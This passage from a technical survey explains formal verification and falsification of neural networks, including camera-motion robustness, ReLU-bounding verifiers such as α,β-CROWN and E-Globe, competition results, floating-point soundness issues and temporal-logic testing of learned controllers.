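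When a camera turns, its view takes in things that were outside the original picture, so the program has to make up the pixels at the border. The competition's convention is to fill them with black. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, VENUS proved 34% of the images robust with black filling and 42% when the program mirrored the picture at its edge, so some of the failures with black filling may come from the black strip rather than the change of viewpoint. Mirroring made no difference for traffic signs.

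### Why an aircraft developer wants such a proof

Durand and Gariel work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft developer. Regulators approve an aircraft system for declared operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Durand and colleagues argue that a learned vision system needs formal guarantees under the conditions it can be expected to meet, including a camera slightly out of position. An engineer can state such a condition in degrees and metres, for example "the camera points within 1° of its nominal direction", and the specification can use the same numbers. A limit on how much each pixel may change does not correspond to a physical condition of the aircraft in this way.

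The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence, including robustness testing, that an AI-based system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared domain. A proof over a continuous range of camera angles could supply some of that evidence. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025).

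The case study is a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. Durand and colleagues chose a low-criticality task, in line with current guidance from the American and European authorities. They trained a small network on images from LARD, a public collection of landing approaches, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They labelled an image as showing a runway if the runway filled more than 25 pixels and as showing none if it filled less than one, and left out the cases in between. The network classified about 91% of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of the 187 runways.

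The researchers checked correctly classified test images and could certify 16% of them for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of up to 1°. Training had included randomly rotated, shifted and distorted images, but no method aimed at provable robustness.

The result for shifts is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the camera's height. According to the matrix for sideways movement, a 10-centimetre shift moves the bottom row of such an image by 1.6 pixels if the camera is 1 metre above the ground, but by only 0.016 pixels at 100 metres. If the camera was at 100 metres, loose bounds or a very fragile network would be a more likely reason that 84% of the images failed than a visible change in the scene.

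In the conference abstract, Durand and colleagues call the study the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under such movements. The classifier they tested advises a pilot and does not steer. Each certificate also covers only small movements around one photograph, so even a score of 100% would not show how the classifier behaves on an approach outside the collection.

### Where the formula stops working

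When the camera changes position, a homography treats everything in view as lying in one plane. That suits road markings, signs and runways, but not a building beside the runway, which shifts against the background as the camera moves and may hide part of it. If the camera only rotates, the formula is exact for any scene, because no object can then move in front of another. In both cases, lens distortion has to be known and corrected beforehand.

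The denominator can also reach zero. For yaw this happens at the angle where

tan(yaw) = f / (u − x_c)

In the experiments, the denominator vanished at a yaw between 72° and 90°, depending on the pixel, far outside the ranges tested. The search becomes harder at smaller angles, however, because the source point moves faster as the denominator shrinks. With f = 57.3, the source point for a pixel 16 columns from the centre moves about 1.1 pixels per degree at the start and 16 pixels per degree at a yaw of 60°. K grows in proportion, so the search needs more evaluations. For forward movement, the denominator vanishes when the camera has travelled the distance to the ground point seen at that pixel, so the method needs the camera to stay well away from what it is looking at.

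The camera experiments all vary one movement at a time, while a real aircraft rolls, pitches and drifts at once. The formula covers combined movements, but the computation needed to bound the violation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does in DeepGO. A grid like that of Cohen and colleagues, with 250 cells per parameter, needs 250 evaluations per pixel for one parameter and about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for six. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes a different approach that covers all six dimensions of the camera's pose, and uses it to certify an estimate of where the camera is.

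## Branch and bound inside the network: α,β-CROWN and E-Globe

DeepGO and GeoRobust run a network without reading its weights, so they can divide only the space of inputs. A verifier that reads the weights can also divide the problem by the modes of individual neurons. A ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once the verifier has fixed the mode of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and finding its minimum is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of inputs. The difficulty depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be in either mode. Dividing the problem this way suits images in which every pixel may change slightly, which a search based on a Lipschitz constant cannot handle.

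### Writing a ReLU exactly

Let z be the number entering a ReLU and y the number leaving it, and suppose that z lies between L and U for all allowed inputs. If L is at least zero the neuron is always on, and if U is at most zero it is always off. The remaining neurons, with L below zero and U above it, are called unstable. For each of them, a mixed-integer program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

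y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ U · a

y ≤ z − L · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most zero. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can minimise the margin under these conditions for all neurons at once, but its running time tends to grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

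Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues ran on the ACAS Xu networks, does not use the variable a. It treats z and y as separate numbers and uses the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear conditions. It then repairs the neurons where y is not the ReLU of z, one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two modes only when repairs keep failing.

### From the exact form to two lines

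If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions reduce to three:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

On a graph of y against z, these enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. The relaxed problem allows everything the network can do and more, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin. CROWN, a widely used way of computing such bounds, simplifies the triangle by keeping the upper line and replacing the two lower ones with the single constraint y ≥ αz. As Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, this replacement is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1.

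Take a margin with one unstable neuron and two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

m(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 + x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Here z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and the upper line is 0.5z + 1. The margin subtracts the ReLU, so a lower bound on m needs the upper line:

m ≥ 2.5 + x₁ − x₂ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 1.5 + 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where it is −0.5, so the bound does not prove that m is positive. But running the network at that point gives a margin of 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample. The bound is too low because z is 0 there and the neuron outputs 0, while the upper line allows it to output 1.

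Splitting the neuron removes the error. Where x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.5. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most zero, the margin is 2.5 + x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5. The requirement therefore holds, and the minimum margin is exactly 0.5.

### Carrying the lines through the layers

In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each of these outputs by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the numbers entering that layer. Those numbers are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN repeats the step until it reaches a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds the margin. This function is easy to minimise over a box, because each input can be set separately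 to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

The lines require L and U for every neuron. CROWN gets these by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output, starting from the first layer.

Bounding a ReLU with lines preserves its dependence on the input, which a range loses. In the first section, the toy network of Bunel and colleagues outputs −ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), with z between −4 and 4, and the output must stay above −5. Separate ranges for the two ReLUs gave a lower bound of −8, so the proof needed a split. The lines that bound the two ReLUs from above are 0.5z + 2 and −0.5z + 2, which sum to 4 for every z. The output is therefore at least −4, which proves the requirement without a split.

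The choice of slope can greatly affect the bound. In the network w, whose minimum is 0.1, the two ReLUs receive x − 0.6 and 0.6 − x. A common rule gives each lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. Here it picks 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, which gives the bound w ≥ 0.7 − x and a minimum of −0.3. With equal slopes, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1. An improved version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. This is local search, but the result stays sound because every slope it tries gives a valid lower bound.

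Even the best slopes often leave a gap, because each pair of lines describes only one neuron. Bounds that involve several neurons are tighter but take longer to compute. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons, which they choose with the rules other verifiers use to decide where to split. When they added this to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, it solved 49% more robustness questions on digit classifiers, and its running time fell by 17%.

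### The loop of α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with branch and bound:

1. Bound the margin over the whole problem with α-CROWN. If the lower bound is positive, the specification holds.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into a part where it is on and a part where it is off.
3. Compute a new lower bound for each part. A graphics processor handles many parts at once.
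4. Discard every part whose lower bound is positive. If no parts remain, the specification holds.
5. Choose among the remaining parts, usually those with the lowest bounds, and return to step 2.

The search stops as soon as it finds a real counterexample. Until then, the lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest lower bound among the remaining parts.

Step 3 must account for the condition that each split adds. For a neuron deep in the network, a condition such as z ≥ 0 does not correspond to a smaller box of inputs. β-CROWN handles it by subtracting β · z from the margin, where β can be any number ≥ 0. Where z ≥ 0, this never raises the margin, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole box is a lower bound on the margin there. The program then tunes β to raise that bound.

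The network w shows the effect, although it needs no split. In the part where the first neuron is on, x is at least 0.6 and w equals x − 0.5. Minimising x − 0.5 over the whole interval from 0 to 1 gives −0.5 at x = 0, which is outside the part. Subtracting 1 · (x − 0.6) from x − 0.5 leaves the constant 0.1, which is the true minimum on the part.

With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ parts, so the choice of which neuron to split matters. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, describe a common rule, filtered smart branching. It gives every unstable neuron a quick score for how much a split would raise the bound, then computes a more careful bound for the few best candidates. Splitting every unstable neuron may still not settle a part, because conditions from different layers can contradict each other without the bounds showing it. *Fast and Complete* identified this gap in completeness,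 which an exact linear program closes.

The tool can also split the inputs, which works well when there are few. For small networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. In 2025 its developers added a method that uses the bounds to remove regions where no violation is possible. They report that this more than halved the running time on stability proofs for controllers.

The order in which a search visits the parts affects how soon it finds a counterexample. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the whole problem has a bound of −2.7 and its two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. A search that visits parts in the order they were created has to split both halves. The paper's tool, ABONN, splits the half with −2.65 first and finds a real counterexample there, which avoids two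 bound computations. ABONN was up to 24.7 times as fast as earlier methods on CIFAR-10 problems. When the specification holds, the order matters much less, since a proof has to deal with every part.

### E-Globe: closing the gap from above

α,β-CROWN stops as soon as it knows the sign of the minimum. E-Globe is designed to locate the minimum itself, to within a tolerance ε. Its lower bounds come from β-CROWN, and what it adds is a better way of finding upper bounds. Li and colleagues write each unstable ReLU with two extra numbers, p and q:

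z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p · q = 0

The last condition means that at least one of p and q is zero. If z = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0, and if z = −3, then p = 0 and q = 3. In both cases y is the ReLU of z, so the encoding is exact, and it has no variables restricted to whole numbers. A nonlinear solver, IPOPT, can then adjust the input and all the neurons' values together. In practice, IPOPT allows p · q to be slightly above zero, up to a limit between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, which Li and colleagues found to have a negligible effect on the bound. Running the network on the input that IPOPT returns gives the true output for that input, which removes any error from this tolerance.

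The solver finds only a local minimum. Li and colleagues prove that if every unstable neuron is clearly on or clearly off at the solution, and a standard technical condition holds, then no input with the same on/off pattern gives a lower margin. An input with a different pattern still may. On the network v from the first section, the solver could stop at x = 1, where v is 0.1. One neuron is clearly on there and the other clearly off, and 0.1 is the lowest value for that pattern, but the global minimum is −0.1, at x = 0. We can therefore judge how good an upper bound is only by comparing it with the lower bound.

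E-Globe's loop is similar to that of α,β-CROWN, with three changes:

- It solves the nonlinear program again from time to time, starting from the previous solution. A split changes only a few conditions, and in one test this head start made the solver two to five times as fast.
- It favours splits that agree with the on/off pattern of the best input found so far. The aim is to reach the region that contains the minimum sooner.
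- It stops when the lower bound is positive, when the upper bound is negative, when the gap is at most ε, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The third rule can end a search while zero is still between the bounds. Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as an incomplete verifier but say it handles nearly all instances in practice.

The published pseudocode contains an error. After each split, it sets the global lower bound to the highest of the old bound and the bounds of the two new parts. The correct value is the lowest bound among all the remaining parts. If the new parts had bounds of 0.3 and −0.2, a program that followed the pseudocode would report the network as safe, although the second part might contain a counterexample. In the accompanying description, the update uses all the remaining parts, which suggests that the error is a misprint.

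### What E-Globe's experiments measure

The first test used ten handwritten digits and a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. An exact mixed-integer solver found the true minimum, and the table lists each method's average distance from it.

| Method | Type of bound | Distance, changes up to 0.1 | Distance, changes up to 0.01 | Time, changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | lower | 68.01 | 2.57 | 0.003 s |
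| CROWN | lower | 42.73 | 0.47 | 0.002 s |
| α-CROWN | lower | 35.53 | 0.47 | 0.11 s |
| E-Globe | upper | 0.43 | 0.0004 | 1.36 s |

For changes of up to 0.1, the exact solver took 161 seconds on average. The table compares two different tasks, however, because the first three methods produce bounds that could prove robustness, while an upper bound can only refute it. The results show that a good input is easy to find on these networks and that most of the remaining gap comes from the lower bound, for which E-Globe relies on β-CROWN.

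A gradient attack also gives upper bounds, so it is a fairer comparison. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the attack's bounds were on average 0.204 above the true minimum for changes of up to 0.03, and E-Globe's were 0.003 above it. For changes of up to 0.01, the figures were 0.17 and 0.0005. Any input the attack evaluates gives an upper bound, but Li and colleagues count the attack as having failed whenever it finds no counterexample. They therefore report that it produced an upper bound for only 42% and 21% of the images, respectively, while E-Globe produced one for every image.

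The attack took 0.002 seconds per image on average, while E-Globe took up to 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons. The attack could restart about 5,000 times in ten seconds. A test that gave both methods equal time would show how much of the improvement comes from the encoding.

E-Globe typically computed its upper bound about 100 times as fast as the exact solver ran on problems with more than about 120 unstable neurons. Many of the exact solver's runs hit their time limit of 2,500 seconds. On smaller problems, the exact solver was sometimes faster.

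Li and colleagues tested the complete loop of bounding and splitting on a single image that had taken the exact solver over 2,000 seconds. The gap shrank quickly as the lower bound rose. They report speedups of two to three orders of magnitude over exact solvers, depending on the tolerance ε, which they varied from 0.01 to 1. A tolerance of 1 is enough to settle the verdict only if the margin is large. They do not report how many images the complete tool verifies, so the experiments do not show whether it would settle more questions than α,β-CROWN in the same time.

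### Specifications about two inputs

Robustness around one image compares every altered image with a fixed original. Global robustness is a stronger requirement that lets both inputs vary. If any two inputs in a region differ by at most ε in each coordinate, their outputs must differ by at most δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends branch and bound to such requirements with a tool called SABRE.

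A verifier can run two copies of the network side by side, but bounds computed separately for each copy don't account for how close the two network inputs are. SABRE therefore also bounds the difference between the copies at every neuron. Let d be the difference between a ReLU's inputs in the two copies. The difference between its outputs always lies between 0 and d, because a ReLU never widens a difference or reverses its sign. But if d can range from −1 to 1, the linear bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 in either direction when d is 0. SABRE removes this slack by splitting on the sign of d, whereas earlier methods split on whether one copy's neuron is on or off.

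Fukuda and colleagues tested 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, a verifier that bounds differences without splitting. They then tried the remaining problems with SABRE and two methods that split individual neurons.

| Data | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
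| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE did worse than the other methods on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs were very close. At a distance of 1/256 it solved 5 problems and each of the others solved 16, but at 3/256 it solved 8 and they solved 4.

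SABRE is incomplete, because knowing the sign of d does not determine whether either neuron is on. For the image networks, the optimisation was global only over a box around one image, in which no pixel could change by more than 12/256 of its range.

### A limited number of changed pixels

An attacker might instead change only a few pixels, each by any amount. DeepTRE tries combinations of pixels on a grid of values, so it can miss a failure between grid points. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds that cover every value. The main obstacle is the number of combinations, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image.

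With a linear lower bound on the margin, the worst choice of k pixels is easy to find. The verifier computes how much each pixel could lower the bound and adds up the k largest amounts. If the bound is 3 on the original image and the most damaging pixels could lower it by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is still at least 0.1 after any three pixels change.

When the bound fails, FocusBranch splits the set of combinations into parts. Each part is defined by a group of pixels and a minimum number of changes that must fall within it. For example, one part might contain all ways of changing four pixels in which at least two come from the group {1, 3, 7, 8}. The tool can replace this group with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, because every pair from the original group lies in at least one of them. Once the group contains only the required pixels, the tool can instead require one more pixel, creating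 a new part for each candidate. If a part still fails when all k pixels have been chosen, the tool passes it to a mixed-integer solver. The tool is sound and complete if that solver is.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, excluding images for which they already knew a counterexample. FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. With five pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. Two networks, the largest (34,688 neurons) and the only one for colour photographs, were too hard to test beyond three pixels. Because of the exclusions, these percentages measure the strength of the verifier, not the robustness of the networks.

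### What the competitions have shown

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular sets of problems. An extended track had nine more. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. On each regular set, the best tool received 100 points and the others received a proportional score, so the maximum total was 1,600.

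| Tool | Score | Reported as holding | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported verdicts | The same, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
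| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN lost only 33.1 points in total, so it was at or near the top on all 16 regular sets. The four sets that its team designed therefore cannot explain its win. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the leading tools are converging on its approach, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, and PyRAT again came third.

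The largest network in 2025 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its specifications allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the allowed changes can be tiny. The MetaRoom set, which covers camera movement, allows movements of about 0.00001 metres and turns of about 0.00025°. The two vision transformers in the ViT set have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification easier.

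The last two columns of the table differ because of rounding. Some counterexamples broke the specification on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed breaking the specification by up to one millionth, more "holds" verdicts counted as wrong. This overturned 382 of SobolBox's verdicts, which rest on sampling, and 12 of NeuralSAT's.

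Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues ran each submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment and allowed no tolerance on the input. A tool still received full points if the output for its counterexample missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, but in that case the organisers did not penalise other tools for reporting that the specification holds.

A zero in these columns does not prove that a tool is sound. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers know the answer in advance. For this reason, the SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU sets have known answers. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

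### Rounding as a threat to soundness

Rounding in either the verifier's calculations or the network being verified can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that both complete and incomplete verifiers are affected. They searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's report that a network was robust, and they built a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

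*Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) presents an attack that exploits numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver. The exact encoding of a ReLU illustrates how such errors can arise. If the solver treats any a below 0.00001 as zero and U is a million, the condition y ≤ U · a lets a neuron that should be off output up to 10. This error produces false alarms, which are easy to check, but a solver that rounds away a small number when combining it with much larger ones can also miss a real violation.

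Szász and colleagues note that sound verifiers based on bound propagation avoid the solver's weakness, because they can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the final range contains the exact result. But this guarantee covers only the calculation on real numbers. The deployed network's result also depends on the order in which it adds numbers, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that setting. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it still analyses a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

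One reply is to verify the network's actual program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verifiers can do this. These tools account for number types and the order of operations but scale poorly to large networks, so some practitioners have gone back to treating the network as a function on real numbers, and others have replaced verification with testing. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another option. It represents numbers as multiples of a fixed step, so a verifier can bound the rounding error and include it in the proof, provided the deployed network uses the same arithmetic.

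## Learned controllers: requirements that hold over time

The verifiers described so far check a single run of a network. A controller runs its network many times a second, and each output affects the network's next input. Whether two aircraft that follow ACAS Xu's advice stay apart depends on the whole loop of network, sensors and the physical system under control, which engineers call the plant. A specification for the loop has to describe how the system behaves over time. The optimiser therefore searches over the starting state and everything that acts on the system afterwards, such as a driver's use of the pedals in a car.

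### A score for a whole run

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such specifications. Its "always" and "eventually" are the □ and ♢ of MLS² with time limits attached, as in "always during the first 20 seconds". Every STL formula also has a numerical score, which a program computes from a recorded run by these rules:

- For a condition such as "speed below 50", the score at each moment is the distance to the limit, here 50 minus the speed.
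- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "A until B" considers each moment at which B might come true, takes the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then, and keeps the best result.

Suppose the requirement is "speed always below 50" and the recorded speeds are 42, 47 and 49. These are 8, 3 and 1 below the limit, and the score is the smallest of these margins, 1. If the last speed were 52, the score would be −2, and a negative score means the requirement is violated.

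The rules also work when one operator contains another. Suppose it must always be true during the first 20 seconds that a car's gap to the next car is at least 15 metres at some point in the following 20 seconds. Readings every 10 seconds give gaps of 12, 18, 14, 11 and 13. The windows that start at 0 and 10 seconds both contain the 18, so each scores 3. The window that starts at 20 seconds has a largest gap of 14 and scores −1. "Always" takes the minimum of the three, so the run violates the requirement by 1 metre.

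As Eberhart and Sprunger explain in *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, a positive score means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it does not, while zero settles nothing. The score is therefore a margin, and the system meets its specification if the global minimum over all allowed inputs is positive. (The literature calls this score "robustness", though it has nothing to do with keeping a label unchanged.)

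Eberhart and Sprunger also warn about the gaps between readings. The speed may have passed 50 between the readings of 47 and 49, in which case the score is positive despite a violation. With "eventually", the program can instead report a violation that did not occur, because the only moment that satisfied the requirement fell between two readings.

### Searching for a bad run

Falsification tools treat the system as a black box and minimise the score. The tool chooses an input, a simulator runs the system on it, a monitor computes the score, and an optimiser uses that score to choose the next input. The search stops at the first negative score or when its budget runs out.

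An input such as a throttle position can change at every instant, so the tool first restricts it to signals that a few numbers can describe. For example, a throttle that can change only every five seconds needs six numbers for a 30-second run.

Optimisers differ in how they use earlier scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then simulates the most promising input. An evolutionary method such as CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs, keeps the best, and draws the next batch around them. Tree search treats the search as a series of choices and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well.

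The tool ForeSee applies tree search to the formula itself, because the overall score may not change when the score of one part does. For example, one requirement for a car with automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The score is the larger of two numbers, the highest engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the highest road speed in the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 30, these are 400 and 5, and the score is 400. Driving faster at the same engine speed leaves the score unchanged, so it gives the optimiser no information about road speed. ForeSee picks one part of the formula at a time and lowers that part's score with CMA-ES.

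### Emergency braking with a camera

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies falsification to a simulated car with an automatic brake. Radar measures the distance to an obstacle up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the brake controller relies on an image classifier to detect whether a car is ahead. The requirement is that the distance to a stationary car always stays above zero. The starting speed ranges from 0 to 40 miles per hour, the starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres, and the camera image can be any picture of 1,000 × 600 pixels.

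Nobody can search all those pictures, so Dreossi and colleagues split the problem. They first used Breach, an STL falsifier, to simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. At some speeds and distances, the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, so something else is at fault. At others, the classifier doesn't matter because the car stops in time even when the classifier is always wrong. In the remaining region, the classifier's answer determines whether the car crashes.

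They then looked for classifier errors relevant to this region. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road by varying three numbers (the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness) rather than pixels. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations on AlexNet, an image classifier, and interpolated between the results. The interpolation disagreed with AlexNet on about 9% of 300 further pictures, but it showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognise cars in either lane.

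Finally, they ran the complete simulation on combinations that looked dangerous.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the car ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | far left | 12.41 |

The score is the smallest distance during the run. (The paper's printed rule for a condition of the form p < 0 has the wrong sign, but these scores fit the correct rule.) With the same speed and distance, moving the car ahead from the middle to the far right turns a crash into a stop with 9 metres to spare. This is good evidence that the classifier caused the crash.

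Some classifier errors are harmless. Inception-v3, a more accurate network, missed one car 4.88 metres away, where the controller uses radar instead of the camera. A robustness check on the classifier alone would count that error the same as one that causes a crash.

This search relied little on global optimisation. Evenly spread samples revealed the classifier's errors, a person chose promising combinations from the interpolated map, and the score confirmed the crashes. Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove such systems correct, but they note that the same division could support a proof if a verifier replaced the sampling and covered the whole uncertain region.

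### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining continuous motion with discrete switching. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category, which had eight entrants. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the competition counts simulations instead of seconds because each simulation is computationally demanding.

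The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded for each of five requirements, with the average number of simulations per successful attempt in brackets. The inputs had the same fixed format for every tool. Neural networks control the magnet and the steam condenser.

| Requirement | Random picking | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (tree search) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) |
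|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Car: fourth gear, once engaged, stays for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| Magnet: settles within about 3% of its target | 10 (277) | no result | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
| Magnet: settles within about 4% | 4 (358) | no result | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| Steam condenser: pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | no result | 0 | no result | 0 |

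GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 with the requirement, the names of the input signals and the scores so far to generate new inputs. In all ten attempts, its first simulation exceeded the speed limit, presumably because holding the throttle down without braking is an obvious input to try. Random sampling never kept the throttle high for long enough to exceed the limit. On the gear requirement, where the violating input is less obvious, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling.

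In the magnet results, raising the allowed error from 3% to 4% made violations rarer, and Ψ-TaLiRo's success rate fell from ten out of ten to zero. Violations still existed, since GLLMPro found one every time.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the simulation counts are only roughly comparable. Ψ-TaLiRo, a Python version of the older tool S-TaLiRo, used one budget of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements, and its results date from 2025. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. The developers of ATheNA, another entrant, studied how each model works internally and wrote a guiding function by hand for each requirement.

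### When the search finds nothing

No tool that reported a result for the steam condenser found a violation. As the magnet example shows, this does not mean that the controller is safe. The search also covered only 35 seconds of operation and inputs made of 20 constant pieces, so it could not have found a violation that needs a longer run or an input that changes faster.

Random picking is the only method in the table whose failure to find a violation gives a simple statistical bound. Its ten attempts on the condenser made 15,000 independent draws without a violation, so with 95% confidence, at most about 0.02% of the inputs in that family break the requirement. The same calculation does not work for an optimiser, because it chooses each input based on the earlier ones.

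Part-X, another method within Ψ-TaLiRo, searches for inputs that break a requirement and also estimates what share of the input space they make up, with 95% confidence limits. To do this, it divides the space and fits a statistical model to each part. Its upper limit is zero for one version of the condenser problem, but this doesn't prove that the requirement holds. The upper limit is also zero for a requirement on the car's second gear, which Part-X itself broke in all ten attempts. Random picking needed an average of 74 simulations to break that requirement, so the true share must be around 1%, not zero. The limits depend on how well the fitted models describe the score. Khandait and colleagues publish the limits without analysing them in depth.

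### Proving that a controller settles

A proof about a loop has to cover every starting state and, ideally, all future time. A Lyapunov function makes this possible by reducing the question to a single step. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target, much as a ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Write g(x) for the state one step after x, with the controller switched on. The inequality to prove is

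V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least 10% per step.

The inequality usually holds only near the target. Suppose a controlled system with one state variable moves from x to x² in each step, and let V(x) be the distance from zero. The system moves from 0.5 to 0.25 and on towards zero, but if it starts at 1.5, it moves to 2.25 and keeps growing. With κ = 0.1, the inequality holds exactly when x is between −0.9 and 0.9.

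α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of inputs, while the region where V is small can have any shape. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, therefore choose a box B and a level ρ, and have the verifier check that for every x in B

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and g(x) lies in B

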